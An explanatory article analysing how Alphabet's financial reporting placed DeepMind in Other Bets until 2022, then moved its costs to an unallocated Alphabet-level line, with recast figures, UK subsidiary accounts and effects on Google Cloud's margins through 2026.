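# How Alphabet's financial reporting moved DeepMind out of Other Bets

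## DeepMind within Other Bets, 2014 to 2022

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020). In 2015 Google reorganised under a new listed parent company, Alphabet, which also owns much smaller businesses, now including the self-driving car company Waymo. Starting with the results for the fourth quarter of 2015, Alphabet reported Google's figures separately from those of its other businesses, which it grouped as Other Bets. DeepMind was part of Other Bets until the end of 2022. Since the first quarter of 2023, Alphabet has reported the laboratory's costs in a company-wide line instead of under any single business, a change it announced in February of that year.

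Two sets of documents relate to DeepMind's finances in the Other Bets years. Alphabet files annual and quarterly reports (the 10-K and the 10-Q) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the subsidiary DeepMind Technologies Limited files annual accounts in Britain. The two sets follow different rules, and readers cannot derive the figures in one from the other by simple subtraction.

### How segment reporting works

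A US listed company publishes consolidated results, which treat the parent and all its subsidiaries as one business, and then breaks them down by segment. The Financial Accounting Standards Board's rules for this breakdown follow what accountants call the management approach, which means the company must report the same segments that its top management uses to run it. The segments therefore depend on how the company is divided up for its "chief operating decision maker", the person or committee who allocates resources among its parts and judges how each is doing. At Alphabet this is the chief executive, who has been Sundar Pichai since 2019.

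A part of a company is an operating segment if it can earn revenue and incur expenses, the decision maker regularly reviews its results, and separate financial information about it exists. The revenue may come entirely from sister companies, so a laboratory with no outside customers can qualify. The company must report a segment separately if the segment accounts for at least a tenth of the combined revenue or combined assets of all segments. It must also do so if the segment's profit or loss is at least a tenth of the total profit of the profitable segments or the total loss of the loss-making ones, whichever is larger. The company may combine segments that fail all these tests into a residual group.

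Alphabet defines Other Bets as "a combination of multiple operating segments that are not individually material" in *FAQs and General Information*, the glossary that accompanies its financial statements. As of September 2025, the glossary's list of members includes Waymo, the health businesses Calico and Verily, the internet provider GFiber, the drone company Wing, the investment funds GV and CapitalG, and the research workshop X.

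A company must also decide how to report costs that its segments share, such as data centres used by several of them. If it divides such a cost among its segments, the rules require only that it do so on a reasonable basis. It can also leave a cost undivided. A fine against the whole group, or the salaries of the central finance department, would not help the chief executive judge a particular segment's performance, and there is often no obvious way to split the cost of research that serves every segment. These costs go in a separate unallocated line, so that the segments and that line add up to the consolidated result.

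In a simplified example, a company earns $100 million from advertising and $5 million from a group of ventures. One venture, a research laboratory, costs $6 million a year and has no outside revenue. Advertising and the ventures share data centres that cost $10 million, and the company divides that cost between them by use. The head office costs $4 million, and the chief executive holds neither segment responsible for it.

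| Millions of dollars | Advertising | Ventures | Unallocated | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 5 | 0 | 105 |
| Own costs | 60 | 15 | 4 | 79 |
| Share of data centres | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Operating result | 32 | −12 | −4 | 16 |

The table shows that the ventures lost 12 million. That figure includes the laboratory's 6 million and the 9 million that the other ventures spent, but an outsider cannot separate the two from the table. The loss also depends on how the company allocates costs. If it had split the data centre costs equally, the ventures would have lost 15 million and advertising would have earned 35 million. If it moved the laboratory's own costs to the unallocated column, the ventures' loss would halve to 6 million and the unallocated costs would rise to 10 million. The company's total is 16 million in each case.

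### What Alphabet's filings disclosed

Alphabet reported a single operating loss for all of Other Bets, with no separate line for DeepMind, so outsiders could not tell from these figures how much of the loss was DeepMind's. Alphabet's earnings release for the fourth quarter of 2020 gave Other Bets operating losses of $3,358 million in 2018, $4,824 million in 2019 and $4,476 million in 2020. The loss then grew to $5,281 million in 2021 and $6,083 million in 2022, as first reported, before Alphabet restated those two years without DeepMind.

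The size tests help explain why Alphabet did not have to report DeepMind as a separate segment. Google Services, the segment that contains search, advertising and YouTube, made an operating profit of $54.606 billion in 2020. To meet the profit test, a business would have needed a loss of about a tenth of that, or $5.5 billion, which is more than all the Other Bets lost together. DeepMind's British subsidiary had costs of £780 million that year, or about a billion dollars, so on those figures the laboratory fell far short. The tests set only a minimum, so Alphabet could have chosen to report DeepMind separately, but it had no evident obligation to do so.

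Alphabet disclosed more about DeepMind's research than about its finances. In his letter to investors in Alphabet's review of 2022, Pichai wrote that DeepMind's AlphaFold database, a collection of predicted protein structures, had grown from about one million entries to 200 million that year. Alphabet's segment figures did not show how much of the Other Bets loss came from DeepMind.

### The accounts of DeepMind Technologies Limited

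DeepMind's British accounts provide a closer answer. Alphabet owns all of DeepMind Technologies Limited, but the company still files annual accounts at Companies House, the public register, as every UK limited company must. The table covers 2019 to 2024; accounts for 2025 were due at the end of September 2026.

| Year | Turnover (£ million) | Costs (£ million) | Profit or loss for the year (£ million) |
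|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 265.5 | 717 | −476.6 |
| 2020 | 826.2 | 780 | 43.8 |
| 2021 | 1,364.7 | 1,253.5 | 102.4 |
| 2022 | 1,080.7 | 1,009.6 | 60.9 |
| 2023 | 1,526.9 | 1,390.6 | 112.9 |
| 2024 | 1,325.4 | 1,114.3 | 173.9 |

The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from press reports of the filings. Turnover is from ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, costs are from TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021), and the 2019 loss is from BusinessLIVE. The figures for 2021 and 2022 are from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023). The remaining figures come from its accounts for the next two years, *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) and *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. From 2021 on, "costs" means the administration expenses in the profit and loss statement.

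The table shows that DeepMind's turnover tripled in 2020 while its costs rose by less than a tenth, turning a loss of almost half a billion pounds into a profit. This would be a remarkable recovery for an ordinary business, but DeepMind's customers are other Alphabet companies. TechTalks cited a source who had told CNBC that the jump might be "creative accounting", since Alphabet can set whatever price it likes for work that one subsidiary does for another. DeepMind did not comment on that.

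According to its accounting policies for 2022, DeepMind calculates its service fee by adding a margin to the expenses of the work. Subsidiaries that do contract research commonly charge this way, because tax authorities expect companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would. The auditors, Ernst & Young, reviewed DeepMind's pricing policy as part of their audit. Under such a contract, DeepMind makes a profit whenever the margin is positive, even if no one outside Alphabet ever pays for the research.

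It also means that turnover follows costs. In 2022 the company's costs fell by £244 million, mainly because staff costs fell, and its turnover fell by £284 million. In 2023 costs rose by £381 million and turnover by £446 million. The accounts do not give the agreed margin. Turnover exceeded administration expenses by about 9 percent in 2021, 7 percent in 2022 and 10 percent in 2023, and then by 19 percent in 2024. Because of that larger gap, the company reported its largest profit of the period in 2024 even though its sales fell.

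Profit from billing another part of the same company disappears on consolidation. Suppose the laboratory in the invented company bills the advertising business 7 million dollars for its research. The laboratory then reports turnover of 7 million, costs of 6 million and a profit of 1 million. The advertising business has an extra cost of 7 million, which cancels the laboratory's turnover, so the company as a whole still earns 105 million from outside and makes a profit of 16 million. A loan waived within the group cancels out in the same way. In 2019 Google's Irish unit waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind, which BusinessLIVE reported as help with DeepMind's losses. The waiver strengthened the British company's balance sheet but left Alphabet as a whole no richer or poorer.

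The British company's costs are more informative than its profit, because it has to pay its researchers regardless of what it charges for their work. In 2020 its staff costs were £467 million, about 60 percent of its total costs, for a workforce that TechTalks put at around 1,000. At the average exchange rates of the time, its total costs were about $1.7 billion in 2021, equal to roughly a third of the Other Bets loss that year, and about $1.25 billion in 2022, equal to roughly a fifth.

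These fractions give an order of magnitude at best, partly because they assume that the whole cost stayed in Other Bets. If Google paid the service fee, and Alphabet counted such fees when it measured its segments, some or all of the cost of DeepMind's work was already in Google's results. The British accounts do not show whether this happened, because they do not name the companies that pay. DeepMind uses legal exemptions to omit a breakdown of its turnover and details of its dealings with other wholly owned Alphabet subsidiaries.

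The legal company is also a poor match for the laboratory. Other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce and charge it for the cost. It owns almost no equipment. At the end of 2024 its only tangible assets were furniture and fittings with a book value of £176,000, so the computers on which DeepMind trains its models must belong to someone else. Their cost appears in these accounts only to the extent that another Alphabet company bills it for them. In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with the Brain team of Google Research, which was a large change for the people involved, but DeepMind's directors wrote that it "had no impact on the operations of the company" that year.

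Billing between Alphabet companies had a large effect on DeepMind's reported expenses in 2024. Staff and related costs rose from £826 million to £1,012 million, while other administration expenses fell from about £564 million to about £102 million. DeepMind's directors attributed the fall in total expenses to lower recharges from other group companies, but did not name the services concerned. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the research itself became cheaper, and Alphabet as a whole could have spent more even as its other companies billed DeepMind less.

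### What changed in late 2020

Alphabet's change to its reporting segments in late 2020 affected Google, not Other Bets, although some accounts date DeepMind's exit from Other Bets to that time. On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2020, the company announced that it would report Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, as a separate segment. Ahead of the year-end results, Alphabet's chief accounting officer, Amie Thuener, set out the new segments in *2020 10-K/Earnings Release Announcements*. Alphabet split the old Google segment into Google Services and Google Cloud, and said the third segment, Other Bets, "remains unchanged from its historical presentation".

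DeepMind therefore stayed entirely within Other Bets. Reuters still listed it there, alongside Google Fiber and Verily, in its February 2021 report on those results. The new layout did reveal the cloud business's operating loss, which was $5,607 million in 2020 and which the profits of search and advertising had previously obscured. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2021) already lists the return on the company's investments in "our Google Cloud segment" among the uncertainties for investors.

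The mistaken date may come from a misreading of the wording on unallocated costs. In the same notice, Thuener wrote that "unallocated corporate costs" included corporate initiatives, shared functions such as finance and legal, fines and settlements, and "costs associated with certain shared research and development activities". A reader who knows that DeepMind later moved to this line could easily think the last phrase refers to it. But the phrase described costs that Alphabet left outside all three segments, and DeepMind was still in the Other Bets segment.

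Alphabet's unallocated costs included various kinds of expense, and fines could exceed all the rest combined. Alphabet reported unallocated costs of $7.907 billion for 2018, including a single fine of $5.1 billion, and $5.299 billion for 2019, including $2.3 billion for a fine and a legal settlement. Without those items, the totals were about $2.8 billion in 2018 and $3.0 billion in 2019, compared with $3.3 billion in 2020. Alphabet did not include DeepMind's costs in this line until the first quarter of 2023.

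## The move to corporate costs in early 2023

Alphabet (2023) announced in its earnings release of 2 February that it was moving DeepMind from Other Bets to the company's corporate costs, effective that January. It attributed the change to the laboratory's "increasing collaboration with Google Services, Google Cloud, and Other Bets". It also said it would recast earlier periods, restating them as if the new method had already applied.

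Pichai and the finance chief, Ruth Porat, discussed the move further on a call that afternoon (Alphabet, *2022 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2023). Pichai said that DeepMind had worked increasingly with groups across Google and the Other Bets over the past few years. Eric Sheridan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, then asked about the Other Bets losses, which he said were higher than some outsiders thought they should be. Porat replied that Alphabet was watching the pace of investment and each venture's chances of making money. She then brought up DeepMind again, although Sheridan had not mentioned it. She said Alphabet consolidates an Other Bet into Google "only when that Bet supports products and services within ...", or Alphabet more broadly. Her example was Chronicle, a cybersecurity venture that Alphabet had earlier combined with its cloud business. DeepMind qualified because its research supported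 every segment.

Chronicle is a precedent for DeepMind's move out of Other Bets, but not for its move to corporate costs. Chronicle went into Google Cloud, so its costs count against that segment's result, whereas DeepMind's now count against no segment. Porat's rule explains why a laboratory that works for search and cloud no longer belongs among the non-Google ventures. It does not explain why Alphabet left the laboratory's cost undivided, since the company routinely divides other shared costs. According to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2023) for the first quarter, the company manages data centres and offices centrally and charges their costs to the segments, generally by usage, headcount or revenue. Research is arguably harder to divide in this way.

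In February 2023, Alphabet announced that it would move DeepMind from one combined total, Other Bets, to another, corporate costs. It did not promise a separate figure for DeepMind, but Business Insider's *Google is making a change to its earnings report next quarter* (2023) reported the announcement as a decision to begin disclosing investments in AI.

### The April notice

Thuener, the chief accounting officer, gave the details on 20 April in Alphabet's *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023), five days before the first-quarter results. Her notice described two changes to how Alphabet measured its segments. Besides moving DeepMind, Alphabet had "updated and simplified" its methods for dividing shared costs, a change the February release had not mentioned. The stated purpose of this second change was to give business leaders "increased transparency for decision-making".

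Thuener gave two examples of the new methods. Alphabet now charged Google Services for the previously unallocated costs of certain corporate initiatives that support consumer products. It also began to divide the cost of centrally managed research and development, including the tools that its programmers share, by a new measure of how much each segment benefits. Overall, she wrote, the changes moved more of the unallocated costs to the segments and some of Google Cloud's costs to Google Services.

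The two changes therefore pushed the unallocated line in opposite directions. Alphabet's description of that line included "certain shared R&D activities" in February but began with "AI-focused shared R&D activities" in April. This suggests that Alphabet moved other shared research costs to the segments in the same quarter that it moved DeepMind's costs into the unallocated line. Alphabet announced DeepMind's merger with Google's Brain team on 20 April, too late to affect the first-quarter figures.

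### The recast figures

Alphabet (2023) published both the old and the recast results in its first-quarter release of 25 April. In this table, a positive change means a higher profit, a smaller loss or a lower cost.

| Operating result ($ million) | 2021, old | 2021, recast | Change | 2022, old | 2022, recast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 91,855 | 88,132 | −3,723 | 86,572 | 82,699 | −3,873 |
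| Google Cloud | −3,099 | −2,282 | +817 | −2,968 | −1,922 | +1,046 |
| Other Bets | −5,281 | −4,051 | +1,230 | −6,083 | −4,636 | +1,447 |
| Unallocated | −4,761 | −3,085 | +1,676 | −2,679 | −1,299 | +1,380 |
| Alphabet | 78,714 | 78,714 | 0 | 74,842 | 74,842 | 0 |

The changes in each year sum to zero. Unallocated costs fell in both years even though Alphabet had added DeepMind to them, so the new allocation methods must have removed more costs than DeepMind added.

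If the whole change in Other Bets came from DeepMind, the laboratory added $1,447 million to unallocated costs in 2022. Those costs still fell by $1,380 million, so Alphabet must have moved $2,827 million out of them and into the segments. Google Services took on that amount plus the $1,046 million that left Google Cloud, which accounts for the $3,873 million fall in Google Services' profit. On the same assumption for 2021, $1,230 million moved into unallocated costs and $2,906 million moved out.

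The recast total for 2022, $1,299 million, is smaller than the $1,447 million that DeepMind supposedly added to it. This is possible because the total also includes gains and losses on currency hedges, contracts that protect Alphabet's foreign revenue against exchange-rate changes. The hedges gained about $2.0 billion in 2022. Without that gain, unallocated costs were about $4.6 billion under the old method and $3.3 billion after the recast, and DeepMind would account for a little under half of the recast amount.

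### An estimate of DeepMind's loss

The $1,447 million is the closest these filings come to reporting DeepMind's operating loss for 2022. It is about 24 percent of the Other Bets loss that Alphabet originally reported for that year, and the equivalent for 2021 is 23 percent. An amount of this size would equal less than 4 percent of the $39.5 billion that Alphabet spent on research and development in 2022.

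The estimate of $1,447 million for DeepMind's loss is exact only if the new allocation methods did not change the costs charged to the rest of Other Bets. Alphabet did not say whether they did, and it published a single recast covering both the new methods and DeepMind's move. If the new methods charged the remaining ventures $200 million more, for example, DeepMind's loss was $1,647 million, and if they charged $200 million less, it was $1,247 million. Thuener's statement that more unallocated costs now went to the segments makes an extra charge somewhat more likely, which would mean the estimate is too low. But the new measure of benefit could also have reduced what ventures such as Waymo paid for shared programming tools.

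The quarterly figures for 2022 give some support to the simple reading.

| 2022 ($ million) | Other Bets, old | Other Bets, recast | Difference | Google Cloud, old | Google Cloud, recast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −1,155 | −835 | 320 | −931 | −706 | 225 |
| Second quarter | −1,686 | −1,339 | 347 | −858 | −590 | 268 |
| Third quarter | −1,611 | −1,225 | 386 | −699 | −440 | 259 |
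| Fourth quarter | −1,631 | −1,237 | 394 | −480 | −186 | 294 |

The difference for Other Bets rose a little each quarter, as the costs of a growing laboratory might. The change in unallocated costs, which mixes both effects, was much less regular and ranged from $191 million to $534 million.

An operating loss is costs minus revenue, so DeepMind's costs equal its loss only if no revenue left Other Bets with it. Alphabet's historical recast tables cover only operating results, which suggests that Other Bets revenue did not change. DeepMind's British accounts show that it billed other Alphabet companies about $1.3 billion in 2022, more than the $1.1 billion in revenue that Porat reported for all of Other Bets that year, before the recast. Other Bets revenue cannot have included all of DeepMind's fees, and it probably included none, since Alphabet says that it came mainly from health technology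 and internet services. If so, $1,447 million is an estimate of DeepMind's costs as well as its loss.

After the February announcement, *Alphabet 4Q'22 Earnings Update* (2023), from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, warned that Other Bets' losses could grow without DeepMind, because the laboratory had reportedly made a profit in 2020. The losses instead shrank in the recast results, so Alphabet evidently had not credited Other Bets with enough of DeepMind's internal fees to cover the laboratory's costs.

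The British accounts do not closely match the size of the estimate from the recast. DeepMind's British costs were some $500 million above the estimate in 2021 and some $200 million below it in 2022. Between those years, the British costs fell by 19 percent in pounds, while the recast difference rose by 18 percent. The Decoder's *DeepMind's 2022 financials reveal 39% cut in staff costs, 40% profit decrease* (2023) presented the fall in British staff costs as a cut by the laboratory, but the recast figures are a reason to doubt that DeepMind's overall costs fell in 2022.

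Computing may explain part of the mismatch. Alphabet charges its segments for using its data centres, so the Other Bets loss should have included DeepMind's computing, which the British accounts may have left out. Heavier use of computers in 2022 could therefore have raised the Other Bets loss without raising the costs in the British accounts. Staff pay, including pay in shares, is another possible cause, because the accounts do not explain how the group calculates the staff costs it recharges to DeepMind. The new allocation methods may also have affected Other Bets differently in the two years. Both sources put DeepMind's annual cost between one and two billion dollars, but it is unclear whether that cost rose or fell from 2021 to 2022.

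### Google Cloud's first profit

In the first quarter of 2023, Google Cloud reported operating income of $191 million on revenue of $7,454 million. Data Center Dynamics' *Q1 2023 cloud results* (2023) noted that this was the first profit since Alphabet began reporting the business separately. Because the profit coincided with the new allocation methods, some observers were cautious about it. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that it "came a little earlier due to changes in its cost accounting". MBI Deep Dives' *Alphabet 1Q'23 Earnings Update* (2023), whose author owned Alphabet shares, made a similar point.

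The quarterly table shows that the new methods improved Google Cloud's result by between $225 million and $294 million in each quarter of 2022. If they had a similar effect in the first quarter of 2023, Google Cloud would have lost between $34 million and $103 million under the old methods instead of making a profit. This is a rough extrapolation, because Alphabet did not publish that quarter's result under the old methods.

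A separate accounting change also helped Google Cloud's profit. Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, so a new $12,000 server adds $3,000 a year to expenses over four years but only $2,000 over six. In January 2023 Alphabet raised its estimate for servers from four years to six, and for certain network equipment from five to six. This reduced depreciation across the company by $988 million in the first quarter. Alphabet did not give Google Cloud's share of the reduction, but a fifth of it would have exceeded Google Cloud's entire profit for the quarter. Alphabet did not restate 2022 for this change, so comparisons with that year mix the old and new estimates. Microsoft had made a similar change the previous July (CIO Dive, 2023).

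Two smaller changes worked in the same direction. Alphabet moved its annual share awards to employees from January to March, which delayed some pay expense until the second quarter. It also kept almost all the costs of its January layoffs and office closures out of the segments. Those charges made up $2.5 billion of that quarter's $3.288 billion in unallocated costs, which included DeepMind for the first time. On Alphabet's *2023 Q1 Earnings Call* (2023), Porat mentioned the layoff charges, the server lives, the share awards and the new allocation methods before she gave Google Cloud's result.

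These adjustments probably explain why Google Cloud became profitable in that quarter, but they explain less of its improvement over the year. Alphabet compared the $191 million profit with the recast loss of $706 million a year earlier, not the original loss of $931 million, so the allocation change did not contribute to the $897 million improvement. In the 10-Q, Alphabet attributes the improvement mainly to revenue growth of $1.6 billion, or 28 percent, and also to the longer server lives and later share awards. Google Cloud's losses had been shrinking every quarter under the old methods too, so it would probably have reached a profit later in 2023 anyway. By the first quarter of 2026, it brought in 18 percent of Alphabet's revenue (Oreskovic, 2026, *Google Cloud revenue is now 18% of Alphabet’s business*).

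The broader criticism is that Alphabet made its weaker segments look better by lowering the reported profit of Google Services, which could easily absorb the reduction. The recast reduced Google Cloud's 2022 loss by 35 percent and the Other Bets loss by 24 percent, while it reduced Google Services' profit by only 4.5 percent. Analysts had asked about both loss-making segments on the February call, but Alphabet disclosed the allocation change only after the first quarter had ended. Outsiders cannot judge whether the new methods gave managers better information, because the company did not publish the formulas.

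The recast tables are the best evidence that Alphabet was not trying to mislead. They show how much each segment had gained or lost in every quarter of 2022, and they made the new results look worse in places. The Other Bets loss of $1,225 million in the first quarter of 2023 was 47 percent larger than the recast loss of $835 million for the same quarter of 2022, but only 6 percent larger than the $1,155 million that Alphabet had originally reported.

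## Google DeepMind in Alphabet's accounts, 2023 to 2026

Alphabet's unallocated costs rose from $1.3 billion in 2022, as recast, to $16.8 billion in 2025. Much of the increase reflects spending on AI models. Some of it came from reorganisations that moved researchers' costs from Google Services to the unallocated line, and some was unrelated to AI.

### The teams that joined

The first transfer followed DeepMind's merger with the Brain team, a deep-learning group, in April 2023. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who had led Google Research, became chief scientist of both Google Research and Google DeepMind.

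Brain's costs counted against Google Services until the second quarter of 2023, when Alphabet began reporting them in the unallocated line. Alphabet did not recast earlier periods for this change, so the 2022 comparison figure in its 2023 annual results was still $1,299 million, which included DeepMind but not Brain. Outsiders could estimate DeepMind's cost from the figures Alphabet recast when it moved DeepMind, but they can't do the same for Brain. The change raised Google Services' profit by the amount of Brain's costs, which Alphabet did not publish.

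In April 2024 Pichai moved the remaining teams in Google Research that built AI models into Google DeepMind. Their costs also left Google Services, starting in the second quarter of 2024, and Alphabet again applied the change only to later periods. *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, Alphabet's segment note for 2025, still gives the 2023 results as first reported. Every year-on-year comparison from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2025 was therefore between a quarter after a team's costs had moved and a quarter before. This made Google Services' profit growth look a little better and the growth in unallocated costs look worse.

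The third transfer came in October 2024, when the team behind the Gemini app, Google's consumer chatbot, joined Google DeepMind. This team's costs are harder to trace and could be in either Google Services or Alphabet's unallocated line. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists Google Gemini among the core products of Google Services, which also receives the revenue from Google One, a subscription that includes access to the best Gemini models. The current segment note assigns the development of "general AI models" to the unallocated line, but the app is not itself a model, and the note does not mention the team. If the costs did leave Google Services, Alphabet did not restate 2023 for the change.

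Isomorphic Labs, an offshoot of DeepMind, is still in Other Bets. Hassabis founded the drug-discovery company in 2021 to build on DeepMind's work on proteins.

### How the description changed

Until early 2023 Alphabet called the line "corporate costs, unallocated". By its 2023 annual report, it had renamed the line "Alphabet-level activities" and added the development of its general AI models to the description. The new name fits better because the line includes one of the world's largest AI research programmes.

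In a note to its 10-Q for the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet specifies that the shared AI research includes "employee compensation expenses and technical infrastructure usage costs" for developing the general models. The accounts of DeepMind's British subsidiary may leave out much of the infrastructure cost, which covers the computing that researchers use to build the models.

The same note describes an activity and does not name Google DeepMind. The word "certain" before "AI-focused shared research and development activities" allows for some AI research to stay in the segments. Elsewhere in the 10-Q, and in the 10-K for 2025, Alphabet describes the centralised work as "advanced research in AI and developing the frontier models that serve our businesses". That fairly describes what Google DeepMind does, but a reader who did not know about the earlier transfers could not tell from the note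 that this line includes the laboratory's costs.

### The losses since 2023

The table gives the operating loss of Alphabet-level activities as reported and without the effect of currency hedges. A hedging gain reduces the reported loss, so the last column adds hedging gains to the reported loss and subtracts hedging losses from it.

| Period | Reported loss ($ million) | Hedging gain or loss ($ million) | Loss without hedging ($ million) |
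|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9,186 | 236 | 9,422 |
| 2024 | 10,541 | 211 | 10,752 |
| 2025 | 16,760 | −127 | 16,633 |
| First half of 2025 | 6,399 | 148 | 6,547 |
| First half of 2026 | 11,180 | −74 | 11,106 |

The last column equals the costs in the line. For the first half of 2026, adding $11,106 million to the costs of the three segments gives $149,226 million, the total costs and expenses that Alphabet reported. The line made up 7.4 percent of the company's costs in that half, up from 5.2 percent a year earlier.

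The reported loss grew by 15 percent in 2024 and by 59 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 75 percent larger than in the first half of 2025. The transfers of 2023 and 2024 cannot explain the 75 percent increase, because they were all made before 2025. Most of the increase came in the second half of 2025, when costs excluding hedging were about $10.1 billion, up 54 percent from the first half. Those costs rose only 10 percent more in the first half of 2026, so the year-over-year comparison makes recent growth look faster than it was.

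Press reports on the third quarter of 2026 provide only enough data to calculate a combined figure for Google Services and Alphabet-level activities. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives operating income of $40.58 billion for Alphabet and $11.12 billion for Google Cloud. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gives an Other Bets loss of $2.05 billion. Google Services' profit minus the Alphabet-level loss must therefore have been about $31.5 billion, down from $33.8 billion in the second quarter.

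Neither report splits that sum. If Google Services earned as much as in the second quarter, the Alphabet-level loss grew from $5.8 billion to about $8.0 billion. If the loss instead stayed the same, Google Services' profit fell by about $2.2 billion. A legal charge may account for some of the change. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet recorded $1.0 billion in the third quarter for two fines under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, and Alphabet has charged such items to both lines in the past.

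### Why the line is not Google DeepMind's budget

DeepMind appears to have cost $1.4 billion in 2022, an estimate that covers the laboratory alone. The $16.8 billion loss in 2025 covers a much larger organisation as well as several kinds of corporate expense, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth in the laboratory's budget.

Two items unrelated to the cost of AI research account for more than half of the increase in the loss reported for 2023. That loss was seven times the recast loss for 2022, an increase of about $7.9 billion. Hedging gains fell from about $2.0 billion in 2022 to $236 million in 2023, which added about $1.7 billion to the loss, and the layoffs and office closures of the first quarter added another $2.5 billion.

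Without the hedges and the first-quarter charges, the line roughly doubled, from about $3.3 billion in 2022 to $6.9 billion in 2023, instead of growing sevenfold. The $6.9 billion is still too high as an estimate of AI research costs because it includes head-office costs, philanthropy, and charges from later in the year for workforce and office reductions. In the glossary to its financial statements, Alphabet says it had such charges throughout 2023 and 2024 and recorded the "substantial majority" of them in this line. The figure also includes Brain's costs for three quarters of 2023, which belong in an estimate for Google DeepMind but make 2023 hard to compare with 2022.

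For the second quarter of 2026, an outsider can remove much less. The reported loss was $5,789 million, and adding back a hedging gain of $106 million gives costs of $5,895 million. The segment note gives no amounts for severance, office reductions, philanthropy or central departments. The costs exclude the $1.5 billion in damages owed to PriceRunner, a price-comparison service, which Alphabet recorded that quarter, because the 10-Q shows that it charged them to Google Services.

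The timing of legal costs can also mislead readers. In July 2026 Alphabet paid $5.2 billion, including interest, for the European Commission's 2018 Android fine. It had recorded the expense in earlier years, so the payment reduced its cash without adding to its operating loss.

Alphabet pays for data centres long before most of their cost appears in its results. In the first half of 2026 it spent $80.6 billion on property and equipment and recorded $13.6 billion in depreciation. Hong reports another $51.4 billion of capital expenditures in the third quarter. Google DeepMind uses some of this equipment, and its share of the depreciation enters the Alphabet-level line gradually, as a charge for computing. The Alphabet-level operating loss is therefore a poor measure of how much Alphabet is investing in computers for its researchers.

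In a footnote to its segment results, Alphabet states that Alphabet-level activities "primarily reflect expenses related to our shared AI research and development". If "primarily" means more than half, shared AI research cost between $5.6 billion and the line's full $11.1 billion in the first half of 2026. The footnote also makes it unlikely that corporate overheads dominate the line now, as layoffs did in early 2023.

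Even the upper figure would be less than a third of Alphabet's total research and development expense of $35.3 billion for the half. Most of the company's research and development is therefore still in the segments, including engineering for search, YouTube, cloud software and Waymo. Google DeepMind's costs cover only part of Alphabet's AI work.

### What the arrangement leaves out

Alphabet divides the costs of Google Services and Google Cloud into employee compensation and everything else. In the first half of 2026, Google Cloud spent $13.4 billion on employee compensation and $16.0 billion on everything else. Alphabet does not publish the same split for Alphabet-level activities, so outsiders cannot tell whether those costs grew because it hired more researchers, paid them more or gave them more computers.

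The 10-Q also does not explain why the loss from Alphabet-level activities grew by $4.8 billion in the half. It does give reasons for the change in each of the three segments' results, including Other Bets, whose loss grew by only $1.4 billion, mainly because of employee compensation and outside services. Company-wide research and development figures are a partial substitute. That spending rose by $7.9 billion, of which higher employee compensation accounted for $5.3 billion and depreciation for $1.1 billion. Pay may well have driven the Alphabet-level increase too, but the company-wide figures also include engineers in every segment.

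Apart from hedging, Alphabet-level activities have no revenue. Revenue from Gemini is reported in the segments that sell it. Google Services includes what consumers pay for Gemini through Google One, and Google Cloud includes what businesses pay for it through the cloud platform's AI services and Google Workspace, the company's office software. Gemini also helps produce answers in search, which earns revenue from advertising. Xinhua reports that the Gemini app had reached one billion users by October 2026, but Alphabet's segment results do not show how much revenue those users bring in. Investors therefore cannot compare the cost of developing the models with the revenue they earn.

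### The effect on segment margins

Alphabet does not charge the shared cost of developing Gemini to the segments that sell it, so their reported margins are higher than they would be if it did. In the first half of 2026, the operating margin was 43.5 percent at Google Services and 34.4 percent at Google Cloud. If Alphabet had divided the whole Alphabet-level loss between them in proportion to revenue, both margins would have been about 4.9 points lower, at 38.6 and 29.5 percent. If it had split the loss equally, Google Services' margin would have been 40.5 percent and Google Cloud's 21.9 percent. These figures overstate the effect because part of the loss is ordinary corporate expense, but they show how much Google Cloud's margin depends on how the cost is divided.

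Google Cloud sells access to Gemini without bearing the full cost of developing it. The objection therefore matters most to investors comparing Google Cloud with a rival that must pay for its own models or someone else's.

Alphabet has good reasons to leave the cost undivided. A new general model can improve search, YouTube, cloud services and Waymo, so any formula for dividing its cost would be partly arbitrary, and the heads of those businesses do not decide how much Alphabet spends on it. Dividing the cost would also not change Alphabet's total profit before interest, investment gains and tax, which was $80.5 billion in the first half of 2026.

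Alphabet charges its segments for their share of central computing, except the computing used to develop general models, so the segments bear the cost of running models. For example, the cost of answering a customer's question to Gemini falls on the segment that provides the service. Alphabet names higher usage costs for technical infrastructure as one of the two main expenses that held back Google Cloud's profit growth in the first half of 2026.

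The models serve every segment, but Alphabet already divides the cost of shared data centres and programming tools. It could presumably estimate each segment's use of Gemini as well, or publish the development cost separately and let investors decide how to treat it. Publishing the cost separately would answer most of the objection without an arbitrary formula.

The arrangement makes Google Cloud look more profitable, but the size of this effect has changed a great deal since 2023. The next table compares the segment's operating income with the entire Alphabet-level loss.

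| Period | Google Cloud operating income ($ million) | Google Cloud margin | Alphabet-level loss ($ million) | Google Cloud income as a share of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,716 | 5.2% | 9,186 | 19% |
| 2024 | 6,112 | 14.1% | 10,541 | 58% |
| 2025 | 13,910 | 23.7% | 16,760 | 83% |
| First half of 2026 | 15,412 | 34.4% | 11,180 | 138% |

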